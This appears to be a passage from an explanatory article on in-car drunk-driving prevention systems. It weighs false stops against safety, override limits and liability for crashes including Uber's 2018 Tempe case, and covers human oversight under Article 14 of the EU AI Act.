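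Drunk driving kills more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, and IIHS has estimated that technology of this kind could eventually save over 9,000 of them. The technology might have prevented both Ford crashes by keeping the Ford's driver from setting out in Philadelphia and the stopped Honda's driver from setting out in San Antonio.

The main obstacle is that drunk driving is rare as a share of all trips. Americans make very roughly 200 billion car trips a year. Suppose the driver is over the legal alcohol limit on one trip in 1,000, and the technology catches 95% of those cases.

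| Sober trips it wrongly stops | Share of stops that are justified | Needless stops in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 2 million |

Even in the last row, where 99% of stops are justified, the cars would strand more than 5,000 sober people a day. Some sober people would probably be stopped more often than others. If the system judges drivers by their eyes or steering, it might keep someone with an eye condition or a tremor from starting her car every morning.

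Refusing to start is fairly safe when the car is on a driveway, but much less so when a woman is fleeing a violent partner or a wildfire. She needs an override, but a drunk driver would use it too. Limiting the override rather than the veto may help. Suppose each driver could overrule the car once a month. If the car wrongly refused one trip in 10,000, a sober driver who makes 1,000 trips a year would need the override about once a decade, while somebody who drives home drunk every Friday would use it up in the first week. A single drunken trip can still kill, so the car might also have to limit its speed whenever a driver uses the override.

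The mandate gives the car the final decision, while Tesla's accelerator lets the driver override the car. One reason to treat them differently is that alcohol damages the judgement a driver needs to decide whether the car was wrong to stop her. Her insistence that she is fine is therefore almost no evidence that she is. A sober driver who overrides her car has usually seen something it missed.

The Katy driver was apparently sober, so a breath or blood-alcohol sensor would have let him drive. If he really did pass out, a system that monitored drivers for any kind of incapacity might have detected it.

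### Who answers for the harm?

People who can override a system also take on blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term **moral crumple zone** for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the machine and the company that built it.

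A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what she means. An Uber test car, a Volvo, was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The employee supervising it had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

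Elish's term fits the Katy crash less well because, on the evidence so far, the machine was about to turn and the driver stopped it, rather than just failing to catch a machine's mistake. However, Electrek argues that Tesla's design encourages drivers to keep a foot ready on the accelerator and hurry the car along, and a court could find that this contributed to the crash.

Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla. They can point to a case in Florida, where a driver using Autopilot also had his foot on the accelerator before a fatal crash. The jury put 67% of the blame on him and 33% on Tesla, and found the company liable for $243 million. Dividing the blame seems better than looking for one culprit, since a driver can be reckless and the car's design can make that easy.

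Liability also affects where designers set a guardian's threshold for intervening. If a carmaker pays for crashes caused by false braking but not for those its system fails to prevent, it has a reason to make the guardian intervene too rarely. If it pays only for missed interventions, the guardian will intervene too often. The company would have to bear some of the cost of both errors to get the balance right.

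Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for many uses. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval law.

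Article 14 requires the maker to provide the means of control, which answers part of Elish's complaint, but it cannot ensure that the overseer notices when something is wrong. A company could install a stop button, train a clerk to use it, and then blame her for not pressing it after a thousand uneventful hours. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A fair test would be to plant errors and see whether the overseers catch them.

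Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to be the person whose action the AI has blocked. If a car wrongly classifies a driver as drunk, the power to override it could belong to someone she can phone, who is sober, can ask her a few questions, and is accountable for letting her drive.
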